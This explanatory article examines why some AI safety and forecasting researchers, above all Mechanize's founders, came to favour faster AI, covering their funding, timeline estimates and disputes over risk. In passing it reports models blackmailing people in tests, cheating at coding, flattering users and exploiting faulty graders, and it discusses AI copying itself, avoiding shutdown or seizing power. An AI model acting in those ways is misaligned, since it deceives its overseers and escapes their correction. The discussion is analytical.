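# Why AI safety and forecasting training has produced advocates of faster AI

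## Who moved from AI safety or forecasting to speeding AI up?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. AI forecasting, a related field, is the use of trends, models and judgment to estimate when AI will reach given abilities and what will follow. A small number of people who trained or worked in these fields have gone on to speed AI up. Some are now acceleration advocates, meaning people who argue that advanced AI should arrive sooner or who work openly to make it do so. The best-known case is Mechanize, a San Francisco company that three researchers from the forecasting institute Epoch AI announced in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. Explanations for such moves range from new evidence to money, and people who debate these explanations often group together researchers who did quite different things.

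### What the field does and who pays for it

Safety researchers worry about large harms. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction, or someone might use one to build a weapon or seize a country. Some researchers worry more about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their say as AI takes over the work that gave them bargaining power. Most of these worries concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Technical researchers study how models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that make them behave safely. Policy researchers work on laws and standards. Forecasters give both groups estimates, called timelines, of when AGI or a comparable milestone will arrive.

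Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has for years mattered more than any other funder. It gives away mainly the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has funded much AI safety work. It also funds forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two grants to that institute, recommended in February 2025 and together worth $10.08 million over three years.

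A newcomer typically takes a reading course, then does a mentored fellowship for a few months, then looks for a job at a nonprofit or an AI company. The reading covers the arguments that AGI could come within years or decades and could go very badly. The practical training covers how developers build language models, how to adjust and test them, and how their performance rises with computing power. Forecasters learn more about chips, training costs and the economics of growth, and some of them build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Nearly all of this is useful to a company that wants to make AI more capable. Acceleration advocates also share the reading course's premise that AI may soon transform the world, but they disagree with the field about what to do about it.

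### Epoch AI before the split

Epoch AI opened in April 2022 with a founding team of seven, including Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. According to *Announcing Epoch*, its purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The founders worked closely with Open Philanthropy and with Rethink Priorities, a research group that served as the new organization's legal home and ran its operations. By the time of the *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, it had 13 staff. Epoch AI wanted to "enable better governance" of the coming transition to transformative AI, partly by studying which levers can influence AI progress.

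Knowledge of such levers helps someone who wants to slow AI down about as much as someone who wants to speed it up. Commenting on *Announcing Epoch* on the EA Forum, one reader argued for more openness about this kind of research but added that Epoch still had a responsibility to be mindful of how its work could cause harm.

Open Philanthropy treated Epoch as a safety grantee. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant, $1,960,000 in June 2022, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." In April 2023 Open Philanthropy added $6,922,565 under the same heading. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a third grant of $4,132,488 over two years, made in February 2025. The three grants total just over $13 million, all for general support, so Epoch could spend them on whatever research it chose.

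Before founding Mechanize, Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil studied how fast AI was improving and how it would affect the economy. Besiroglu and Barnett published a method for estimating AI timelines from the computing power that training requires. In 2023, Besiroglu and Erdil reviewed the arguments over "explosive growth," in which the economy would grow about ten times faster than it does today. They judged it plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. In March 2025, Epoch's newsletter published an essay in which Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating scientific research. A month later, the three founders based Mechanize's business plan on that argument.

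### The announcement of April 2025

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (April 17, 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil introduced a startup that would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy." They were betting against the idea that AI's main value would come from "geniuses in a data center," a phrase that echoes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans without going badly wrong, and that the right training material would fix this.

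The founders sized the market by adding up wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals cover all human labor, so they are a poor guide to what any one supplier could earn, but they show what the founders meant by full automation. They expected the resulting growth to bring abundance and much higher living standards, and wrote that their vision was "to realize this potential as soon as possible." Speed was therefore part of their stated aim, rather than a regrettable necessity or a by-product.

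The investors they named included Nat Friedman, former head of the code-hosting site GitHub; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the announcement at the time in *You Better Mechanize*, and his copy also lists Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The version on the company's site no longer lists him.

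### What Mechanize sells

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task many times. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely next time. An RL environment is the simulated task together with its automatic grading. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) describes each environment for a coding agent as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. Mechanize gives the examples of building a new feature, reorganizing existing code and debugging an application. The company sells the environments to leading AI developers for training and trains no models itself.

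Developers buy these environments because models learn long tasks poorly from text alone. The internet has plenty of finished software but few records of the weeks of mistakes behind it, so a model needs somewhere to practice. Environments take labor to build because their software has to resemble what people use and their graders have to be hard to fool. A model trained this way will learn to exploit a faulty grader as readily as it learns to do the job. Mechanize complained that existing environments lacked internet access, other agents to work with and realistic software tools, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company's solution was to combine recordings of people at work with practice in richer simulated offices, until an agent could do the whole job of a software developer.

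All this is capabilities work, meaning its main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Mechanize was not the only company doing it. Fortune (2026) reported that another startup, Deeptune, had raised $43 million to build what it calls training gyms, which simulate the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep software running. Rivals would have filled some of Mechanize's orders, so any estimate of how much Mechanize sped up AI has to allow for that.

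### How people took it

The reaction was quick, and much of it was bitter. Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, replied to Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted her along with users who now doubted Epoch's integrity. One of them saw the news as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier models. Besiroglu had told a reporter that wages could rise in jobs that complement AI, and that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare.

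Others objected more calmly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but thought the new venture would be a huge loss for most people and a step toward runaway AI. Jan Kulveit, who researches gradual disempowerment, compared automating the economy without a plan for that problem to building superintelligence without a plan for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the safety community is good at finding levers of power over AI, and that this keeps leading people to grab them. He added that the people who grab them are usually not the ones who found them, but in this case they were.

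Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever been part of the safety community. After talking with him, Ngo called the case a less central example of the pattern he had described, but he still held that the pattern was real. Tao Lin, who had known all three founders for several years, agreed with Besiroglu's account. He recalled that the founders had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration, and he said he did not feel betrayed.

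The announcement also drew some approval. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, hoped that automating particular kinds of labor would draw effort away from general superintelligence, which he considers far more dangerous. Ngo answered that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialized product. The announcement's wording supports Ngo, because handling long tasks with no clear measure of success, coordinating with others and reordering priorities after an interruption are among the most general skills.

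### From startup to Google DeepMind

Mechanize survived, although other onlookers in 2025 had thought the quarrel overblown because startups with grand aims usually come to nothing. The company concentrated on software engineering, where code gives a grader something definite to check. In May 2026 it published GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld games console from scratch. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, mentions both the test and a funding round in April. By August the company had about 35 people.

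That month Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Dina explained that Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to evaluate and develop Google's models, and would take a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology, leaving Mechanize free to license it to others. Mechanize would continue to exist and would still own what it had built.

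The hiring went through. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a 新浪网 article relaying a second Business Insider story, reports that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile put him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August, and that more than ten Mechanize engineers moved there too. The article says Mechanize lost its founding team and continues under a new chief executive, but Besiroglu is the only founder it names as a DeepMind employee. It also says the financial terms are public but doesn't give them, so the price remains unclear.

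Within about sixteen months, the chief executive and part of the staff of a company that many had dismissed had moved to Google, one of the largest AI developers. The deal shows that Google valued the people and their methods, but nobody has measured how much sooner any AI system will arrive because of them.

### Did safety money pay for the company?

No documents support the literal claim, made by some critics, that money given to reduce AI risk ended up paying for Mechanize. Open Philanthropy is not on Mechanize's list of investors, and no published grant went to the company.

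A weaker version of the claim has more support. Open Philanthropy was a principal funder of Epoch, which paid the founders' salaries while they developed the view of automation on which they then built a business. The third grant came two months before the announcement. Barnett had already left Epoch by then, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so," according to a post by Erdil that Dyos reported. The two therefore briefly worked at a nonprofit with safety funding after publicly launching a company to automate the economy.

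The available evidence doesn't establish whether Mechanize's founders did any of the company's work on Epoch's time. Critics have alleged that they did, mostly from memory of posts they could no longer find. The public record contains research on the economics of automation, but no environments or automation tools built at Epoch for Mechanize. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the narrower question of whether Mechanize ought to pay Epoch for any use of its benchmarks. Defenders answer that Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts and data and received them, and that nobody has identified a promise the founders broke. Both sides can be right, because a grant can pay for good research and also give people skills and reputations that they later use for something the donor dislikes.

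### Two looser cases

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined the FTX Future Fund in early 2022, not long after leaving Columbia University. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, much of it to reduce long-term risks such as those from AI. Its team resigned that November as the exchange collapsed. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that his warnings to the board about poor security had counted against him. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays in which he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that the United States must expand its supply of electricity and chips, protect its AI labs' secrets and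 stay ahead of China. He then ran an investment firm that bets on this expansion. He still considers loss of control over AI a real danger, and wants the United States to use part of its lead to solve the problem.

The founders of Anthropic are an older and much larger case. Dario Amodei led safety research at OpenAI and also co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay its release, which would give the company a lead and time to make the model safe. In January 2020 he and several colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, published "scaling laws," formulas relating a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. GPT-3 followed within months, and other companies took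 notice. In 2021 the group left after a dispute with OpenAI's leadership and started Anthropic, saying they meant to put safety first. Critics within the safety movement think all of this sped AI up, whatever the group intended, and part of the work did begin as alignment research. Unlike the founders of Mechanize, though, Amodei and his colleagues defended speed as a means to safety.

### Three different things

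All of these people get called "accelerationists", but the word covers at least three positions. Someone may advocate speed because they expect AI's benefits to be large and see delay as harmful. Someone may prefer slower progress but race anyway, because they believe that rivals will press on regardless and that it is better to lead. Or someone may speed AI up as a side effect of other work, such as measuring what models can do.

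One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every rival developer agreed to stop and could be trusted to do so. An advocate of speed would want to carry on. A reluctant racer should be relieved and slow down, and if they found reasons to continue, there would be grounds to doubt their reluctance. The agreement would change little for someone whose work speeds up AI only by accident, since they were never trying to beat a rival.

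The Mechanize founders openly advocate faster AI. Anthropic's founders have described themselves as reluctant racers, which their critics dispute. Aschenbrenner favors racing on behalf of a country and shows little reluctance about building the technology. If Epoch's published data sped AI up, that was a side effect, and the same is true of much mainstream safety work. Ngo wrote in a December 2024 post, which thezvi reprinted, that publishing tests of dangerous abilities and raising awareness of them inside AI companies looks very similar to what one would do to accelerate automated AI research. Researchers who don't know that their work speeds AI up have some excuse, but those who learn this and continue have decided that the work is worth doing anyway.

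### Six explanations and the order of events

Critics, colleagues and the people themselves have offered six explanations for such moves. Each implies what should have happened first, so dated statements can count for or against it. This is a rough test, because people may say something publicly long after they come to believe it, and several explanations can be true of the same person.

- Changed beliefs: studying AI persuaded them that it was less dangerous, or further off, than the field supposed. Their doubts should appear after they entered the field and before any company or job offer.
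- Different values: they weighed the same outcomes differently, for instance by giving more weight to people alive now. Their preference for speed should go back a long way and should not depend on any new estimate of the risk.
- Money and careers: pay, shares or prospects drew them. Their views should shift once the money is on offer, or their conduct should change while their stated views stay put.
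- Closeness to fast progress: daily work on improving systems made speed seem normal or exciting. The shift should be gradual, should come after they started that work, and should be strongest in those nearest to it.
- Belief in inevitability: they concluded that AGI would be built whatever they did. That conclusion should precede the move, and their support for speed should weaken if a general slowdown becomes credible.
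- Recruitment: the field took in people who already leaned this way. Their writing from before they joined should show the same views, with little change afterward.

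## Did forecasting work change their view of the risk or the timing?

Mechanize's founders justify their company with claims about how AI will develop, many of which they had already made at Epoch. In 2025 they expected full automation to take a decade or more, and most of its value to come from automating ordinary work. They doubted that self-improvement would make AI advance suddenly, and they found the usual arguments for catastrophe weak. Someone who believed all this could reasonably want AI sooner. It is harder to establish whether forecasting led them to these beliefs, and the answer differs for the risk and the timing.

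### Decades away

Patel released an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu on April 17, 2025, the day they announced the company. Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu guessed it would happen about five years sooner.

They reasoned mainly from computing power. Over the previous ten years, developers had increased the computation in their largest training runs about tenfold a year. Besiroglu counted roughly three big new abilities from that growth: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly about code and mathematics. That is about one for every thousandfold increase. He thought limits on energy and chip production would allow perhaps three or four more tenfold increases before AI took up a sizable share of the world economy. At the same rate, those increases would add about one more ability, but doing a remote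 worker's job requires several that models lacked, such as keeping a long project on track and acting independently.

The count is rough, and Patel challenged it. He said that once developers had a good language model, teaching it to reason took only about 1 percent more computation, so long-term planning might require just as little. Besiroglu replied that the amount looks small only in hindsight, because teaching models to reason depended on years of expensive work.

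Nine days later, Erdil (2025) used revenue to reach a similar date in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do from home. At its recent exponential growth rate, the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its revenue had risen by about the same amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil assumed growth between these two rates, partly because internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed sharply. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten.

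Erdil checked this against the human brain. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power he attributes to all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips had about one two-thousandth of the brains' combined power. Both calculations state their assumptions clearly, so it is easy to see where they could go wrong. Without the slowdown in revenue, his method gives a date in the early 2030s.

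### Ordinary work and no sudden takeoff

Three weeks before the launch, Erdil and Barnett explained on Epoch's podcast (*Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*) why they distrusted the picture of a "country of geniuses" in a data center. They said that economies spend very little on mathematicians and biologists, and that most wages go to people who organize, maintain, move and repair things, and adapt when plans fail. Research matters, but new technology also depends on many other things, so they thought automating mathematics alone would not set off a wave of inventions.

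They added an argument from evolution, known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computation to get from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. People vary that much at chess because evolution never selected for it. Almost everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that the underlying skills evolved over a very long time and will be hard for engineers to copy. Erdil's favorite example was Anthropic's model Claude playing Pokémon, where it could explain how to get out of a certain cave but then spent days stuck in it.

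This argument helped the founders decide what kind of company to start. It matters much less to the question of whether to start one, since someone who feared AI could also agree that its value lies in ordinary work.

Their doubts about an "intelligence explosion" matter more. In that scenario, AI becomes good enough at AI research to find ways to run more and better copies of itself on the same chips. Those copies find further improvements, and within months the system is far beyond human control. Besiroglu accepted the logic but questioned the numbers. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and existing estimates leave it unclear whether extra researchers, human or artificial, could make up for that. Researchers also need chips for experiments. He noted that software has tended to improve at about the same pace as hardware, and that laboratories with many chips have produced most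 of the important new methods.

Patel answered with an informal survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI. Researchers had told Kokotajlo that with a thirtieth of their computing power they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil thought one person's experience was a poor guide, because that person would still benefit from discoveries others made with plenty of chips. Nobody has tested this by cutting a whole industry's computing power. A critic on LessWrong also objected that Erdil's model leaves out AI much smarter and faster than any person. If everyone alive thought 50 times more slowly and nobody was cleverer than today's median person, technology would surely advance more slowly, so it may advance faster if minds become faster and cleverer.

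Erdil conceded that his arguments here "are not very strong." He gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. That is low by the standards of the safety field, but still a substantial chance of something many safety researchers consider especially dangerous.

When Mechanize chose software engineering for its first product, critics objected that coding is the skill most likely to start such a loop. The defense on the EA Forum was that such a loop is unlikely, so automating software engineering mostly means automating one large, well-paid part of office work. If that forecast is wrong, Mechanize's first product was about the most dangerous one it could have chosen.

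### The founders disagreed about when

On the podcast, Erdil and Barnett compared their estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year for a couple of years running. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. Barnett remarked that the gap between them was about as wide as the gap between him and Dario Amodei, who expected Nobel-level AI within a year or two. The founders' public estimates look like this:

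| Date | Who | Milestone | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI could do any job that can be done remotely | 30 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | About 35 years |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 5% a year | 10–15 years |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI could do everything a remote worker does | About 20 years |
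| April 2025 | Besiroglu | AI could do everything a remote worker does | About 15 years |

The first row comes from *AI Timelines* (2023), a dialogue between Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was 4 years and Cotra's was 13.

Erdil and Besiroglu announced a company together less than three weeks after the podcast came out, although their estimates differed by a factor of two or three. The founders therefore can't have shared a belief that AGI is far off. Their estimates had also moved in opposite directions. Erdil halved his estimate for remote work in about a year and a half, largely because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), Besiroglu was one of the few prominent forecasters who moved their dates later between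 2023 and 2025.

Erdil and Barnett came to expect AGI sooner as they studied it, and they founded the company anyway. Before Erdil knew much about AI, he might have put growth of 30 percent a year about two centuries away. Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century.

### Why a long wait could support speed or patience

If AGI is 20 years away, one response is to wait and see how it develops. Safety researchers would have two decades to work, governments could try out laws and correct them, and no single company would have much reason to cut corners to gain a few months. Waiting looks sensible if AI will eventually be very valuable and nobody is about to lose control of it.

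The same forecast can also make people impatient. Many people alive today will die within 20 years, and some would live if new medicines came sooner. A technology that spreads slowly through the economy gives people time to notice faults and fix them, so speeding up AI seems less reckless than it would in the last months before a sudden takeoff. Someone who believes this may see the wait for AGI as a problem to solve.

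These responses differ in their estimates of how speed affects risk. Erdil told Patel that each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million people alive today. That seems high, since about 60 million people die each year, and it assumes that AI would prevent almost all deaths. Even on Erdil's figure, bringing AGI forward by a year would save lives on balance only if it added less than about 1.2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, because 100 million is about 1.2 percent of the world's population. That limit is the same whether AGI is five years away or 25. It would be far stricter for someone who also counts future generations, and whether to count them is partly a question of values.

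The founders said they didn't know whether speed makes a disaster more or less likely. Erdil argued that a pause would achieve little, because safety research needs powerful models to work on. He said researchers limited to the computers of 2016 would have discovered almost none of the methods they now rely on, and people who paused in 2025 would have made similarly little progress ten years later. When Patel asked whether speed helped with safety or made no difference, Erdil said it made no difference, and that the earlier benefits were therefore reason enough to favor speed.

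This belief supports acceleration more directly than a long timeline or even a low estimate of the danger does. A person could put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent and still favor speed if they thought delay wouldn't lower it. Erdil's example of 2016, when researchers had no capable language models to study, is a good argument against stopping forever at a low level of computing power. But it doesn't show that a slower increase would be useless. Researchers in 2025 had many capable models and a long list of unanswered questions about them. With a slower increase, they would still reach each new level and would have longer to study it.

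### Doubts about the danger

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In the book, they argue that training gives an AI goals its makers can't predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

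Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding, flattered users or praised Hitler. The founders' first objection was that these are all recognizably human failings, and therefore poor evidence of alien drives.

The founders then attacked the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold far less information than its brain and none of what it learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method for training AI, adjusts every connection in the network. The founders thought this was closer to raising a child, who will very likely come to condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does.

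Finally, they rejected the claim that engineers get only one try. They argued that AI will pass through many levels of power between harmless and unstoppable, and that developers can correct mistakes along the way. They gave Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but still couldn't take over the world.

The reply to the evolutionary comparison is the strongest of these arguments, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If models become what developers train them to be, models trained with flawed graders learn to cheat. The founders list this behavior, called reward hacking, among the plausible future risks, and Mechanize's business depends on building graders that models can't fool. It is also unclear why human failings should be reassuring in a system that may be far more powerful than a person. The argument about gradual correction works only if progress is gradual,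 so it depends on Erdil's case against a sudden takeoff, which is uncertain. Critics add that practice on weak models may not prepare anyone for the first model that could win a fight against humans.

The essay deals with violent takeover. In the interview with Patel, the founders had accepted that AI will eventually run most of the economy and could seize power if it acted together, but they expected it to have little reason to do so. Erdil said the United States could easily invade Guatemala but has little to gain from it. Besiroglu added that even where AI had a lot to gain, war would be wasteful, and a negotiated settlement could leave both sides better off. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that trade protects the weak only while they have something to offer. Once human labor is worthless, AI may gain more by taking people's land, which would still be valuable, than by trading with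 them. The founders also seemed less troubled than their critics by the prospect of people peacefully losing control, so part of this dispute is about which outcomes count as bad.

An essay from November 2025 can't show why the founders started their company that April, because by then they had good reason to defend it. But Barnett had said much the same before the company existed. In October 2023 he argued on LessWrong that GPT-4's good grasp of human values counted against older predictions by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2024 he complained that its researchers made their theory unfalsifiable. He also put the chance of doom this century below 20 percent, and believed several of them put it above 80. Erdil and Besiroglu's clearest public statements date from the spring of 2025.

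The order of events thus fits the idea that beliefs about risk came before the company, at least for Barnett. There is much less evidence that those beliefs changed. None of the three seems to have published a statement of deep alarm and later retreated from it, and Besiroglu denies that the founders ever belonged to the safety community. He told Patel that frustration with bad arguments about the future of AI drove him at Epoch. The founders may have been skeptical of the risk before they began forecasting and remained so as they learned more.

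### Sevilla's change of mind

Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, gave the clearest account of a change. He wrote in April 2025 that he had helped start the organization to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he became more skeptical of the risks as he learned more and events unfolded. He said he worried little about a violent AI takeover, and more about gradual disempowerment and a few people gaining too much power. On balance he supported faster development so that people could benefit earlier, and he also gave reasons involving his own family. In January 2025 he had already called slowing AI down a mistake.

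This fits the belief explanation, because his doubts grew during the work and he wasn't leaving for a startup. But this is his own recollection, and he didn't say which findings persuaded him. He said he had changed his mind often and hadn't always found time to announce it, so outsiders can't easily match each shift to specific evidence. He also said that his views were his own and that Epoch's staff held many different ones.

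Sevilla, too, doubted only some of the dangers. He continued to worry about gradual disempowerment, one of the dangers people raised in objecting to Mechanize. His years at Epoch seem to have changed how he ranked the dangers as well as how large he thought they were.

### Does forecasting make people less worried?

One person's change of mind is weak evidence of how forecasting affects people in general. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, read other teams' reasoning and revised their forecasts. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

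The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

The gap between the superforecasters' low figure and the AI experts' higher one may only reflect who joined each group, not a calming effect of forecasting skill. The superforecasters were already skilled when they arrived, and the AI experts had chosen to study AI, some of them because it worried them. The lack of movement is more useful evidence. If careful forecasting reliably lowered estimates of AI risk, the experts' estimates should have fallen a good deal after months of it, and they didn't. But a few months of part-time argument is little exposure compared with three years at Epoch.

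In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group who disagreed more sharply. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Neither side moved much, and the worried group ended with a median forecast of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 0.12 percent for the skeptics. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point.

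When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including collapses in population and well-being, the groups nearly agreed. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Many skeptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly, but slowly. Views on timing therefore affect estimates of risk, because anyone who expects slow change will give a low probability to any disaster by 2100. Some people at Epoch may also think this way, so a low estimate for this century does not necessarily mean they believe AI is safe.

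By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. Erdil later acknowledged on Epoch's podcast that he had made a similar mistake in his 2023 dialogue.

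The institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk. Both the people who expected doom and the skeptics included good and poor forecasters. The results are stronger evidence against slow timelines than against low risk.

### The same data, the opposite conclusion

Two weeks before Mechanize's launch, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one of two endings, humans go extinct. Sevilla disagreed with both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, but has noted that both relied heavily on Epoch's work.

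Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many of the scenario's details were unlikely, as specific predictions have to be. On the big questions, including timelines and whether AI would end up with the wrong goals, the team had tried to describe what they thought most likely. The team and the Mechanize founders had many of the same charts of chips and training runs, but they disagreed about whether AI researchers could keep improving AI without many more chips, and whether the resulting systems would do what people wanted. Epoch's data can narrow the first disagreement but offers very little evidence on the second.

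New evidence has changed the *AI 2027* forecasters' timelines, but it doesn't seem to have changed which side they were on. It would go too far to say that forecasting made them afraid, since Kokotajlo had worried about AI for years before he arrived at his four-year median in 2023. During 2025 he and Lifland moved their dates later. Then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from their group AI Futures Project, brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's next update moved the dates slightly closer again.

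### Progress since the founders' forecasts

In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that models still only assisted engineers and that anyone using a coding agent had to supervise it closely. A month earlier, Patel had asked Erdil about measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete. That length was then doubling about every seven months. Erdil replied that METR's tasks were neat and self-contained, while real research is full of vague instructions and enormous codebases.

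AI has since improved at software work faster than many forecasters expected, including some who already expected rapid progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written for Planned Obsolescence by a METR employee, reports that software predictions made for the year on January 14 looked much too conservative by the following month. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to just under 30. FutureSearch found that every forecaster in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 had moved their date closer.

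METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) conflicts most sharply with Erdil's view. It uses deliberately conservative assumptions and still gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development. Erdil had argued that this would be about as hard as automating remote work in general, which he expected around 2045. The founders' comments on mathematics also look weaker now. In 2025 Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that would interest a mathematician even slightly, but AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

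None of this refutes the forecast, which was about everything a remote worker does. Code and proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes them unusually easy to train on. Epoch AI made a related point in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), calling benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI can do people's jobs. Besiroglu had said he would change his mind substantially if a model could download an unfamiliar new video game and play it to the end, or if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion. He thought $100 billion was fairly likely and wouldn't change his mind much.

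None of the three founders appears to have published a new date since the spring of 2025. Both Erdil and Besiroglu are on FutureSearch's chart, but its commentary doesn't mention a 2026 update from either. A year after the founders described agents working under close supervision, their company, Mechanize, was giving agents 24 hours to build a complete emulator. It was also complaining, 凤凰网 reported, that public tests sometimes understated what models could do as well as overstating it. The emulator test suggests that Mechanize expects some models to get a long way through it.

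A shorter timeline would also weaken one of the founders' reassurances. Patel asked Besiroglu how likely a software-driven explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. "Quite high," he said, because there wouldn't have been time to build many more chips, so most of the progress would have to come from software. By that reasoning, the sooner AGI arrives, the more likely a sudden takeoff should be, and the harder it should be to count on gradual correction. If acceleration had seemed safe to the founders because timelines were long, the news of 2026 should have given them pause. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August of that year.

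## Did they weigh the outcomes differently?

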